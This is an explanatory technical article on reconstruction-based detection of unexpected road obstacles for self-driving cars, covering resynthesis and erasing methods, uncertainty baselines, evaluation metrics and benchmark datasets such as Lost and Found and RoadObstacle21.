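# Detecting unexpected road obstacles by erasing them or resynthesising the image

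## Why driving models overlook unfamiliar objects, and how a rebuilt image can reveal them

Image reconstruction methods detect road obstacles that a self-driving car's recognition software was not trained to identify, such as a lost crate or a loose tyre. They make a second version of the camera image, in which such an object should have vanished or changed, and then look for differences between the two. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) redraws whole street scenes, and *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) cuts patches out of the road and fills them in again. Both methods need only a single camera image, whereas detecting such objects in practice often requires laser ranging or several cameras.

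Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, still describe models that misclassify unknown road objects or overlook them entirely. However, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) report in *LARAD* that the leading detectors have moved away from reconstruction because of the computation it requires.

### A known label for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list. For a car, this produces a map of the road and other traffic. Much of the research relies on Cityscapes, a collection of street images recorded from a moving vehicle in 50 cities, most of them German (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images by hand, spending more than an hour and a half on each. They used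 30 classes, but the benchmark dropped the rarest, leaving 19. Eight cover people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, truck, bus and train) and three cover the ground (road, sidewalk and terrain). The other eight are sky, vegetation, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light.

A crate fits none of the classes the network learns. The annotators had a label for movable things that fit nowhere else, such as luggage, animals, chairs and wheeled rubbish bins, but that label belongs to a group named "void", and training skips void pixels. A network therefore incurs no penalty during training for labelling a suitcase "road".

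The final step of the network closes off the remaining way out. For each pixel the network computes one raw score, or logit, per class. A function named softmax then converts the 19 logits z into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

For each pixel, the network's probabilities for the 19 known classes always add up to one. There is no class for "something else", so the network must divide the whole probability for each pixel of a lost crate among road, car, person and the other known classes, and the class with the largest share becomes the label. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) notes that such networks cannot classify an object as none of the known categories.

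Designers can loosen this constraint. *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (2024) replaces softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each class separately and so allows a pixel to belong to no class. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* that Mask2Former, a widely used newer segmentation network, has an extra void class. However, a network with either option can still assign an unfamiliar object to a known class. For example, it may give a grey box on grey asphalt a high score for road.

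### Three ways to mislabel a crate

*Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three outcomes when a segmentation network processes an unfamiliar object. The network may outline the object well but assign it the wrong class with high confidence, as when it labels a bird as a person. It may split the object into several classes, as when it labels a dog as part person, part vegetation and part terrain. Or it may blend the object into its background, as when it labels boxes standing in the street as "road". This last outcome is the most dangerous, because the car's map then shows free road where the boxes are.

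An obvious remedy is to flag pixels where the network is unsure. Two common measures of doubt come straight from the softmax probabilities. Entropy, H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), is zero when one class takes all the probability and reaches about 4.25 bits when 19 classes share it equally. Softmax distance is one minus the gap between the two largest probabilities. Some invented numbers for single pixels show how these measures behave:

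| Pixel | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Softmax distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate taken for a car | car 0.95, truck 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Crate broken into a mix | person 0.40, vegetation 0.35, terrain 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| Crate absorbed into the road | road 0.97, sidewalk 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Edge of a real car | car 0.50, road 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An entropy threshold of 0.5 bits catches the fragmented crate, misses the other two and raises a false alarm along the outline of the car. To catch the absorbed crate, the threshold would have to drop below 0.19 bits, but then any stretch of worn asphalt that the network labels "road" with 97% probability would also set off the alarm. Di Biase and colleagues describe the same pattern in real networks, where entropy stays low when the network assigns the object a wrong class or labels it as road, and is often high at the borders of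 ordinary objects.

Part of the problem is that entropy mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Shoeb and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by noisy or ambiguous input, which more training data would not remove, from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned. Only the second kind points to an unknown object, and the two cannot be separated using a single softmax output. Comparing several networks is one way to try to isolate the second kind. In the 2019 study, Lis and colleagues trained one network four times from different random starting points and measured how much the four outputs disagreed. They also tried randomly switching off parts of a single network. In street scenes, the uncertain regions tended not to coincide with the unknown objects, and both techniques raised many false alarms elsewhere.

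Raw logits avoid some of the distortion that softmax introduces, but *Standardized Max Logits* (2021) found that their typical values differ from class to class. An unexpected object labelled as one class can therefore score as more certain than a familiar object of another. The paper's method corrects for this by rescaling the values for each class. Even so, when Shoeb and colleagues compared detectors in 2025, those based on uncertainty generally ranked near the bottom, except for one that had trained on stand-ins for unknown objects.

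### Rebuilding the image and comparing

Reconstruction methods use evidence from the image itself. They rely on the intuition, described by Chan and colleagues, that a rebuilt image should preserve the appearance of known objects better than that of unknown ones. Suppose a wooden crate lies in the lane ahead and the segmentation network has labelled it "road". Details vary, but most methods share the following steps.

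1. Find the road. In the 2020 method, Lis and colleagues take the drivable area to be all pixels labelled road or sidewalk, leaving out the visible part of the car itself. Because of its wrong label, the crate lies inside this area. Had the network labelled it "car", the crate would have left a hole in the drivable area, and the vehicle would not have planned a path through it. Methods that redraw the whole scene can skip this step and search everywhere.

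2. Rebuild the image so that unknown objects are lost. A program that paints a street from the predicted labels finds only "road" where the crate stands, and paints asphalt there. A program that erases the patch and fills it from its surroundings should arrive at asphalt as well.

3. Compare the two images. Plain subtraction would light up almost everywhere, since the new asphalt has a different shade and the lane markings come out slightly wrong. The usual solution is a discrepancy network, which learns to separate meaningful differences from harmless ones. The edges and planks of the crate have no counterpart in the rebuilt image, and the discrepancy network should respond to them while ignoring the change of shade.

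4. Give every pixel an anomaly score, a number for how likely it is to belong to an unexpected obstacle. The crate's pixels might score 0.9 and the asphalt around them 0.1.

5. Apply a threshold. At 0.5, the crate becomes a solid patch marked "obstacle", which the car's planning software can steer around.

The threshold is harder to choose than this example suggests. Shoeb and colleagues note that there are rarely enough labelled unknown objects to calibrate it, and that with some detectors a small shift in the threshold changes the results considerably.

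How easily the crate can be detected also depends on how the network mislabelled it. If the predicted label is "car", a program that generates images from labels draws a car in the crate's place, and the mismatch is large. Di Biase and colleagues found that when the network instead breaks the crate into a noisy patch of labels, image generators cannot produce a clean image for comparison. Entropy is high in this case, so they combined it with the image comparison in a detector named SynBoost.

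The method works only if the rebuilt image omits the crate and keeps the rest of the street, and these aims conflict. A program that reproduces images too faithfully will also reproduce the crate, leaving nothing to detect, while a crude one creates differences all over the road, which makes the discrepancy network's task harder. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, identify the quality of the predicted labels and flaws in the generated images as the main weaknesses of redrawing from labels.

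### The tools

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained together. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish them from real photographs. Each pushes the other to improve until the generated images look realistic. In a conditional GAN, the generator also receives an input that its image must match. Resynthesis generates a new version of the whole image from predicted labels, so the input is the label map. A generator trained on Cityscapes can generate convincing cars and buildings, but it has no label from which to generate a crate.

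Inpainting removes part of an image and fills the gap based on what surrounds it. In 2020, Lis and colleagues used an inpainting program that had already been trained adversarially on Places, a large collection of scene photographs, and did not train it further. On a road, the surroundings are mostly asphalt, so the program tends to fill the gap with asphalt.

An autoencoder compresses an image into a deliberately small internal code, called a bottleneck, and then reconstructs the image from that code. If it has been trained only on normal images, the code should represent anything else poorly. Li and colleagues illustrate this with medical scans, where an autoencoder trained on healthy anatomy reconstructs healthy tissue accurately but makes large errors at a lesion. Street scenes vary far more than scans of one organ, and the 2019 study found that autoencoders applied to them tend to behave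 like image compression, returning a slightly worse copy of everything in view, including the unexpected object.

Pretrained image features help with the comparison. A network that has learned to classify photographs computes many intermediate values, or features, on the way to its answer, and these respond to shapes and structures more than to the exact colour of a pixel. Both Lis's group and Di Biase and colleagues use VGG, a classification network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Di Biase and colleagues turn the features into a perceptual difference between the real image x and the rebuilt image r:

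V(x, r) = Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) ‖Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(r)‖₁

Here Fᵢ denotes the features at layer i, and Mᵢ is the number of them. The formula adds up the absolute differences at each layer, divides by Mᵢ so that large layers do not dominate, and sums over the layers. The result should be low for a red car redrawn in blue and high for a crate redrawn as bare asphalt.

### What "self-supervised" means here

Li and colleagues call resynthesis methods self-supervised, meaning that the methods need no extra data showing unknown objects. In machine learning more broadly, the term refers to training with labels generated from the data itself. For example, in *Many tasks make light work* (2023), a study of medical images, a program inserts an artificial anomaly into a normal image and produces the matching label in the same step, so nobody has to annotate it.

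The road methods create their training examples in a similar way. In 2019, Lis and colleagues gave known objects in the Cityscapes label maps a random wrong class and redrew the image, which produced mismatches at known locations. In 2020, they cut out images of people, vehicles, traffic lights and traffic signs and placed them on the road. This assumes that a discrepancy network that learns to find a traffic sign lying in the lane will also find an unfamiliar object such as a crate.

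The methods are therefore "self-supervised" only in the sense that they need no labelled examples of real unknown obstacles. The segmentation network still learns from hand-labelled images, which take an hour and a half each to label, and the practice obstacles come from the same annotations. Outlier exposure differs in that it trains a detector on objects from another dataset as stand-ins for unknown ones.

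Some methods are hard to classify as trained with or without unknown objects. SynBoost trains partly on the void regions of Cityscapes, which can contain luggage, animals and rubbish bins, all of which might end up in a lane. Di Biase and colleagues concede that this gives up the advantage of needing no unknown objects in training. Surveys therefore classify the method differently. Li and colleagues count it among the self-supervised ones, whereas Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, list it as using anomalous training data and both of Lis's methods as not using any. Pretrained components make classification harder still, because a VGG network trained on ImageNet has already processed photographs of many more kinds of object than the 19 in Cityscapes, even though nobody labelled any of them as an obstacle.

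## How misses and false alarms are counted

A threshold turns a detector's anomaly scores into alarms, and comparing the alarms with hand-drawn labels sorts the pixels into four groups. True positives (TP) are obstacle pixels that the detector flagged, and false negatives (FN) are obstacle pixels that it missed. False positives (FP) are flagged pixels that show no obstacle, and true negatives (TN) are obstacle-free pixels that the detector left alone. Two ratios follow:

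precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacle pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a pixel raises recall but usually lowers precision, so one pair of values describes the detector at only one threshold.

### Scores for pixels

Average precision (AP), which some papers call AuPRC, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall. AP reaches 100% if every obstacle pixel scores higher than every non-obstacle pixel. Random scores give an AP roughly equal to the obstacles' share of the scored pixels, which is often below 1%. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) ranks detectors by AP because obstacle pixels are too rare for the more familiar curve of recall against false positive rate to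 be suitable.

The same benchmark also reports FPR95, because false alarms at high recall matter for safety. FPR95 is the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), at the threshold where recall reaches 95%.

A detector with a low FPR95 can still raise many false alarms. In RoadObstacle21, a test set that Chan and colleagues released with their SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, obstacles fill 0.12% of the image and obstacle-free road fills 39.08%, and the rest is not scored. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is about 2,490 obstacle pixels and 810,000 road pixels. A detector with an FPR95 of 1% catches about 2,360 of the obstacle pixels and wrongly flags about 8,100 road pixels, so its precision is 2,360 / (2,360 + 8,100), or about 23%. For half of the flagged pixels to be correct, FPR95 would have to fall to about 0.3%.

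FPR95 also does not depend on where the false-positive pixels lie. The 8,100 pixels could be specks scattered along the kerb, which later processing might remove, or a solid square 90 pixels wide in the middle of the lane.

A detector can also do well on AP and badly on FPR95. Laskar, Vojir and colleagues (2025) tested DaCUP, a detector that looks for poorly reconstructed pixels, on ISSU, the collection of cluttered street scenes they introduced in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*. On ISSU's still images, with scoring limited to the road, DaCUP had an AP of 85.5% but an FPR95 of 100%. Most obstacle pixels scored high, but about one in twenty scored no higher than the lowest-scoring road pixels, so catching 95% of obstacle pixels meant flagging the whole road.

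The ISSU study adds recall at a false positive rate of 5%, a measure intended for uses that need few false alarms. That rate still allows many of them. Anomalies fill 2.18% of the pixels in ISSU's still images and known classes fill 89.6%, so even a detector that caught every anomalous pixel would have a precision of only about 33% at that rate.

### Scores for whole obstacles

Pixel measures give large objects more weight, as *Lost and Found* (2016) pointed out when it introduced a dataset of lost cargo on roads. Obstacles in RoadObstacle21 range from 18 to 77,435 pixels. If all 327 images are 1920 by 1080, they contain about 814,000 obstacle pixels, and the largest obstacle accounts for nearly a tenth of them. FPR95 allows a detector to miss 5% of obstacle pixels, or about 40,000 here, which is as many as 200 obstacles of 200 pixels each contain.

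The 2016 paper measured how much of each obstacle a detector covered and plotted this against the number of false detections per frame. Chan and colleagues instead count components, which are connected groups of pixels with the same label. Two pixels are connected even if they touch only at a corner.

For each labelled obstacle k, they calculate an adjusted intersection over union:

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂(k)| / |(k ∪ K̂(k)) \ A(k)|

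Here K̂(k) is the union of all flagged patches that overlap the obstacle, A(k) is the set of pixels in other labelled obstacles, and the vertical bars count pixels. The numerator is the correctly flagged part of the obstacle. The denominator is the area that the obstacle and the patches cover together, excluding A(k).

The subtraction matters when obstacles stand close together. Suppose a single patch of 1,100 pixels covers two boxes of 500 pixels each and the 100 pixels between them. The ordinary measure gives each box a score of 500 / 1,100, or 0.45, while the adjusted one gives 500 / 600, or 0.83. Chan and colleagues argue that, for a car, identifying which regions are blocked matters more than counting the objects in them.

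For each flagged patch k̂, they calculate the positive predictive value (PPV), which is precision within that patch:

PPV(k̂) = |k̂ ∩ K(k̂)| / |k̂|

K(k̂) is the union of the labelled obstacles that the patch overlaps. An obstacle counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise as missed. A patch counts as a false alarm if its PPV is τ or less. These counts then give the component-level F1:

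F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

The benchmark averages F1 over the eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. An invented crate of 1,000 pixels, alone in the test set, shows the effect of a poor outline:

| Flagged patch | sIoU | PPV | Crate found at | False alarm at | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 pixels, 600 of them on the crate | 0.55 | 0.86 | 6 of 11 values of τ | none | 55 |
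| 2,500 pixels, covering the whole crate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 27 |
| 200 pixels, all on the crate | 0.20 | 1.00 | none | none | 0 |

The oversized patch would make a car steer around the crate, but at eight thresholds it counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The small patch would at least warn the car that something is there, but the crate counts as missed at every threshold. A reported miss can therefore mean that the detector found the obstacle but outlined it badly. To isolate complete failures, Chan and colleagues also counted the obstacles on which a detector flagged no pixels, which were most common among the smallest obstacles.

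F1 also gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, although hitting a crate and braking for a shadow have very different consequences. A detector that found 300 of RoadObstacle21's 388 obstacles and raised 300 false alarms, almost one per image, would have an F1 of 61 at that value of τ.

### The test sets

The original Lost and Found dataset has 112 stereo video sequences from 13 street scenarios, with 37 types of obstacle. The scenarios include uneven roads, distant objects and strong changes of light. Every tenth frame is labelled, for a total of 2,104. The 2016 paper put 1,068 frames in the test set, whereas later papers count 1,203. It listed 35 objects in the test set, nine of which were absent from the training set. Chan and colleagues count nine object types. These are most likely the same nine, since *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the other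 26 should count as background.

Some of the labelled obstacles are children and bicycles, which a network trained on Cityscapes is already trained to recognise. Chan and colleagues removed those images, along with faulty labels, and named the remainder "NoKnown". *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2022) describes it as 1,709 occurrences of seven lost-cargo items in 12 parking-lot and street scenes. Many frames are nearly identical, with as many as 18 from a single approach to an obstacle, so the 1,709 occurrences are far from independent trials.

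Fishyscapes Lost and Found is a smaller selection of Lost and Found images with corrected labels, and anomalies count wherever they appear in the image. But in their 2020 study, Lis and colleagues scored only the labelled drivable area of these images. Results reported under the same dataset name can therefore refer to different tasks.

RoadAnomaly21 extends the image collection from the 2019 resynthesis study. Its pictures come from the web and mostly show animals and unusual vehicles, such as rickshaws and carriages, along with cones and tents. The objects can appear anywhere in an image and can cover more than a third of it.

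RoadObstacle21 is the closest match to the problem of a crate in the lane. Its creators placed objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Switzerland and Germany, on surfaces including gravel, brick and cracked asphalt. Leaves and wet patches count as road, so flagging them is an error. A further 85 night and bad-weather images form a separate track. Lis's group, which designed the erasing method, had photographed 105 of the 327 main images for its 2020 study, so it already knew nearly a third of them. The benchmark keeps the labels of both its test sets private and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it harder for others to tune a method to the answers.

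The last column below gives the approximate AP of random scores, calculated from the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues report.

| Test set | Images | Labelled obstacles | Object types | Scenes | Scored area | AP of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, test part | 1,203 | 1,864 | 9 | 13 | road | 0.8% |
| Lost and Found NoKnown | 1,043 | 1,709 | 7 | 12 | road | 0.8% |
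| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 100 validation, 275 test | 165 in validation | 7 | 12 | whole image | 0.3% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 262 | 26 | 100 | whole image | 14% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 388 | 31 | 8 | road | 0.3% |

An AP of 50% is thus a much smaller achievement on RoadAnomaly21 than on RoadObstacle21.

Newer test sets have more images, busier scenes or more detailed labels. *OoDIS* (2024) relabels RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found so that each object counts separately, even each box in a stack. ISSU has 980 labelled still images and 1,140 labelled video frames from Indian roads, where obstacles include tyres, water tanks, animals, piles of stones and deep potholes. Annotators marked anomalies only on the road or within two metres of it, and excluded unfamiliar but common things, such as auto-rickshaws, from scoring. Unlike the older sets, ISSU has its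 own training images, so researchers can separate the difficulty of unknown objects from that of an unfamiliar country.

*Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) presents PANIC, a dataset of 800 images recorded in Bonn, with more than 50 unknown classes and over 4,000 objects. Its test and validation images share no unknown classes, so tuning on the validation images cannot teach a detector what the test objects look like.

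*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) combines camera and laser recordings of road anomalies, with three-dimensional labels. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for 52 driving scenes in varied weather. Scores on three-dimensional labels can't be compared directly with the pixel scores of a single-camera method.

### A threshold chosen on the test data

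Component scores require one fixed threshold on the anomaly score, separate from τ. By default, the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark tries every threshold on the labelled test data and keeps the one that gives each method its highest pixel-level F1:

δ* = argmax over δ of 2 · precision(δ) · recall(δ) / (precision(δ) + recall(δ))

Developers cannot use labels to choose a detection threshold for the road ahead of a car, because nobody has labelled that road. They must set the threshold in advance, using other roads and other objects.

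Chan and colleagues varied the threshold for six methods and found that δ* usually came close to the best component-level F1 too, with a maximum shortfall of 4.1 points. They regard this as support for their default, which it is for ranking methods. But it also means that the published component scores are close to the best each method could achieve with any single threshold. A threshold chosen beforehand would probably give lower scores, and the default procedure does not measure how much lower.

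The benchmark's obstacle track has 30 practice images containing 45 obstacles, but Chan and colleagues advise against tuning on them because they do not represent the test set. Entrants may submit finished obstacle maps made with their own threshold, which avoids using test labels to set it. FPR95 does require labels for the test obstacles, to find the 95% point. AP does not depend on any single threshold, so it does not help an engineer choose one.

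The default procedure also uses the test data to set a size filter. It deletes flagged patches smaller than 50 pixels in the obstacle track and 500 in the anomaly track, limits that Chan and colleagues based on the smallest labelled objects. Without this filter, the average F1 of the erasing method on RoadObstacle21 falls from 40.2 to 9.3, because thousands of small false alarms return. However, the filter would also delete a perfect outline of the 18-pixel obstacle.

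### Only the labelled road counts

In RoadObstacle21, everything outside the road is void, so an alarm on a hedge or a shop front does not affect a detector's score. This suits the task, which is mainly to check whether the car's path is clear. However, human annotators outline the road for the benchmark, whereas a moving car has to detect it. If the car's road detector includes part of a verge or cuts out the area around an obstacle, the score does not reflect the resulting errors.

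de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, tested what happens without the restriction. PixOOD rebuilds nothing and instead compares image features with stored examples of the known classes. On Lost and Found, their version had an AP of 87.46% and an FPR95 of 1.81% on the road, but 0.20% and 70.49% over the full frame. They attribute the collapse to false alarms away from the road and call the standard scoring optimistic.

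The labels may explain part of the collapse. De Martino and colleagues describe the Lost and Found labels as complete, but Chan and colleagues report that they cover only the obstacles and the road surface. If Chan and colleagues are right, correctly detecting an unfamiliar object on the pavement would count as a false alarm.

ISSU allows a fairer comparison because its labels cover the known classes throughout the image as well as the anomalies. On its still images, Laskar and colleagues measured an AP of 93.1% for PixOOD on the road and 20.3% over the whole labelled scene, with FPR95 at 4.3% and 39.4% respectively. The drop is smaller than on Lost and Found, but still too large for a road-only score to represent performance on the full camera image.

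## Redrawing the scene from the predicted labels

In 2019, Lis and colleagues built a resynthesis detector that runs three networks in sequence: a segmentation network, a generator that creates a new street scene from the labels alone, and a discrepancy network.

The label map is the bottleneck because it keeps only the outline and class name of each region, discarding details such as colour and texture. If there is an unexpected object such as a crate on the road, the label map, unlike an autoencoder's internal code, can at most record its outline under the wrong class name.

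### The three networks

For the first step, Lis and colleagues tried two segmentation networks, Bayesian SegNet and PSP Net. They trained both on BDD100K, a driving dataset they chose for its variety, so that the networks would handle test photographs that differ from Cityscapes. For the second step, they used pix2pixHD, a conditional GAN for high-resolution images. They trained the generator and the discrepancy network on Cityscapes, with the images reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels to fit into memory.

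The discrepancy network has three streams, one for each of its inputs. Two pass the photograph and the redrawn image through a pretrained VGG network, which produces features at four scales, from fine detail to large shapes. The third passes the predicted labels through a small separate network. At each scale, the discrepancy network merges the three sets of features pixel by pixel and computes a correlation, a number for each pixel that measures how closely the two images' features agree. Further layers enlarge and combine these results, from coarse to fine, until every pixel has an anomaly score.

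The label stream gives the comparison context. A blurry grey shape may be an ordinary flaw in a region labelled "building", but it deserves more attention in a region labelled "road".

### Training on false labels

The discrepancy network trained on known objects with false labels. This label swapping works as follows:

1. Take a Cityscapes photograph and its hand-drawn label map.
2. Pick some of the objects at random, such as one particular car, and replace the label of each with a different class, drawn with equal probability from the evaluation classes.
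3. Redraw the scene from the altered map. If the car's new label is "vegetation", the generator paints a car-shaped bush.
4. Train the discrepancy network to mark the pixels of the altered objects, given the photograph, the redrawn image and the altered map.

Training treats all other differences as harmless. The generator may paint an unaltered car the wrong colour, but that car is still labelled "no discrepancy", so the network learns to ignore such errors.

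Only foreground objects change labels, so the network might have learned to flag every person and vehicle. Lis and colleagues checked for this in a street scene with several pedestrians. The discrepancy network flagged the pedestrians that Bayesian SegNet mislabelled, but flagged nothing when PSP Net labelled them correctly. This is reassuring, but one example doesn't show how often the network flags correctly labelled objects.

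### Tests on Lost and Found and Road Anomaly

The 2019 study reports AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. It is the probability that a randomly chosen obstacle pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen obstacle-free one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Lis and colleagues tested their method on Lost and Found and on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 web images that RoadAnomaly21 later extended. They used none of the test images in training. Their baselines included the two uncertainty measures described earlier and a small autoencoder that reconstructs patches of road.

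| Detector | Lost and Found, whole image | Lost and Found, road only | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resynthesis with Bayesian SegNet | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Resynthesis with PSP Net | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Uncertainty of Bayesian SegNet | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Disagreement of four PSP Nets | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Small road autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

Resynthesis scored highest in every column, and removing either the labels or the redrawn image from the comparison lowered its score. The road autoencoder did well on Lost and Found, whose streets resemble its training images, but its score fell to 0.59 on the unfamiliar surfaces of Road Anomaly.

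The datasets' labels make some of these results hard to interpret. Some false alarms on Lost and Found were for unusual objects that the annotators had not marked, such as a rubbish container at the roadside. Di Biase and colleagues also found Road Anomaly's labels inconsistent, since a rock in the middle of the road counts as an anomaly but a similar rock beside the road does not.

AUROC also makes the method look better than it is, because obstacle pixels are so rare. Di Biase and colleagues re-implemented it with a newer segmentation network and a newer generator, which raised AUROC on Lost and Found from 0.82 to 0.93 for the whole image and from 0.93 to 0.99 for the road. Yet on the Fishyscapes selection of Lost and Found images, this version had an AP of only about 6% over the whole image. When Lis and colleagues scored their original 2019 detector on the drivable area of the Fishyscapes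 validation images, its AP was 64.4%. The two implementations differ, but a gap this large suggests that most of the false alarms lie away from the road.

The design causes two kinds of error. In one test image, the segmentation network labelled animals as people, so the generator painted people and the discrepancy network missed the mismatch. It also missed a load of hay labelled "vegetation". Lis and colleagues point out that the car would still detect such an obstacle, because the label map shows something other than road. The discrepancy network can also raise a false alarm when a known object looks unusual. It flagged an odd fence and a dark sky, although their labels were correct, because the generator painted the kind of fence and sky it had learned from Cityscapes.

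To find out how much the false labels limited the detector, Lis and colleagues also trained the discrepancy network on the real obstacles in the Lost and Found training set. With PSP Net's labels, AUROC over the whole image rose from 0.82 to 0.94. The network can therefore do considerably better than it does when trained on swapped labels. But some of the gain probably comes from familiarity, since most of the objects in the test set also appear in the training set.

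### Simpler and less successful comparisons

Detection depends heavily on how the comparison treats harmless differences. In *This is not what I imagined*, Haldimann, Blum and colleagues (2019) trained a comparison network on small patches instead of whole scenes. It learned to classify a photographed patch as similar to its redrawn version, and as dissimilar to a redrawn patch from a different scene if the two patches' labels differed enough.

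The test used 100 street images from the Mapillary Vistas dataset containing boats or snow, neither of which is a Cityscapes class. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance, while softmax entropy reached 0.73. The test also counted ordinary segmentation mistakes as targets, which favours entropy, but Haldimann and colleagues also considered their method's false positive rate too high. Their older generator, pix2pix, produced low-resolution images, and its training never stabilised. Even slight differences in brightness always triggered a detection, possibly because the training varied brightness and contrast only in the dissimilar patches. This could have taught the network that a change in brightness indicates a mismatch.

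Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize then Compare*, dispensed with a trained comparison when looking for unknown objects. Their method, SynthCP, redraws the scene with a generator named SPADE and then runs the segmentation network a second time, on the redrawn image. At each pixel i, it compares the features from the network's last layer for the photograph x and the redrawn image x̂:

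c(i) = 1 − fᵢ(x)·fᵢ(x̂) / (‖fᵢ(x)‖ ‖fᵢ(x̂)‖)

The cosine distance between the two lists of features is zero when they point in the same direction, whatever their length, and grows as they diverge. A red car redrawn in blue should score low, because the segmentation network has learned to treat both as cars. However, the comparison relies on the same network that mislabelled the object. If its features for a grey box resemble those for asphalt, replacing the box with asphalt in the redrawn image may change them very little.

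Flaws in the redrawn image still caused many false alarms, so Xia and colleagues added a filter based on p, the largest softmax probability at each pixel. The pixel's score remains the cosine distance if p is at most 0.999 and becomes 1 − p if p is higher. This removes false alarms where the segmentation network is very confident, but it also removes any obstacle that the network labels "road" that confidently. For example, a crate pixel with a cosine distance of 0.6 keeps that score if the network labels it "road" with probability 0.97, but its score drops to 0.0005 if the probability is 0.9995.

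Xia and colleagues tested SynthCP on StreetHazards, a dataset with 1,500 test images and 250 types of unusual object.

| Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 2.2% | 91.7% |
| Largest softmax probability alone | 6.6% | 33.7% |
| SynthCP without the filter | 8.1% | 46.0% |
| SynthCP with the filter | 9.3% | 28.4% |

Redrawing the image raised AP even without the filter, but the method needed the filter to beat plain softmax probability on FPR95. Xia and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.999 because it gave a better AP. The scores they list for different cut-offs match the reported test results, so they may have tuned the cut-off to the test images. Even so, an AP of 9.3% means false alarms far outnumber correct detections at most useful thresholds.

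SynthCP also has a version that uses a trained comparison network to predict where a segmentation network has made mistakes on ordinary Cityscapes images. Adding the redrawn image to the comparison network's inputs raised AP for wrongly labelled pixels from 52.2% to 55.5% with one segmentation network, and from 48.8% to 50.0% with another.

### Multiplying the difference by entropy

Generators cannot produce a clean image from a noisy patch of labels. In *Road Obstacle Detection Method Based on an Autoencoder with Semantic Segmentation*, Ohgushi, Horiguchi and Yamanaka (2020) use this failure as evidence of an obstacle. They assume that an unknown object makes the labels ambiguous, which then spoils the redrawn image. They work at Toyota and cite a Japanese government count of about 340,000 road obstacles in 2018.

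Their detector multiplies the two signs together at every pixel:

A = L × S

Here S is the entropy of the predicted labels, and L is a perceptual difference that sums the differences between VGG features at five layers. The comparison needs no training, so only the segmentation network and the generator, a cascaded refinement network, learn from data. The generator receives the class scores from just before the softmax instead of the final labels. This improves the redrawn image, but the extra information could also help the generator reproduce an obstacle.

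A further step favours anomalies with road around them. It divides the image into superpixels, small regions of similar pixels that rarely cross the outline of an object, and gives each superpixel i the score

Lᵢ = αᵢ Σⱼ nⱼ pⱼ exp(−rᵢⱼ² / 2w²)

where αᵢ is the average anomaly score in superpixel i. The sum runs over all superpixels j, with nⱼ the number of pixels in each, pⱼ their average probability of being road, rᵢⱼ the distance between the two centres, and w the median of such distances. A suspicious patch in the middle of a lane has many road pixels nearby and gets a high score. An equally suspicious patch where trees meet the sky gets a low one.

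On Lost and Found, this step raised AUROC over the whole image from 0.81 to 0.96. When only the road was scored, AUROC was 0.95 with or without the step, so the entire gain came from suppressing alarms outside the road. Ohgushi and colleagues also removed one factor at a time from the full system. AUROC fell to 0.94 without the perceptual difference and to 0.92 without entropy, so redrawing the image added only 0.02 to a detector that used entropy and the location of the road.

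Ohgushi and colleagues also built a highway dataset with about 200 test images of real and artificial obstacles. Counting pixels over the whole test set, their full method had an F-measure (the pixel-level version of F1) of 0.45, compared with 0.04 for the 2019 resynthesis method and 0.20 for a segmentation network they trained to recognise obstacles. That network had only about 300 validation images to learn from, so it is a weak test of supervised detection. They describe their own method as needing no prior knowledge of obstacles, but they used the same 300 images to set its threshold. In one image, the method's preference for road suppressed the score of a warning sign fixed to a parked truck, because the sign had too little road around it.

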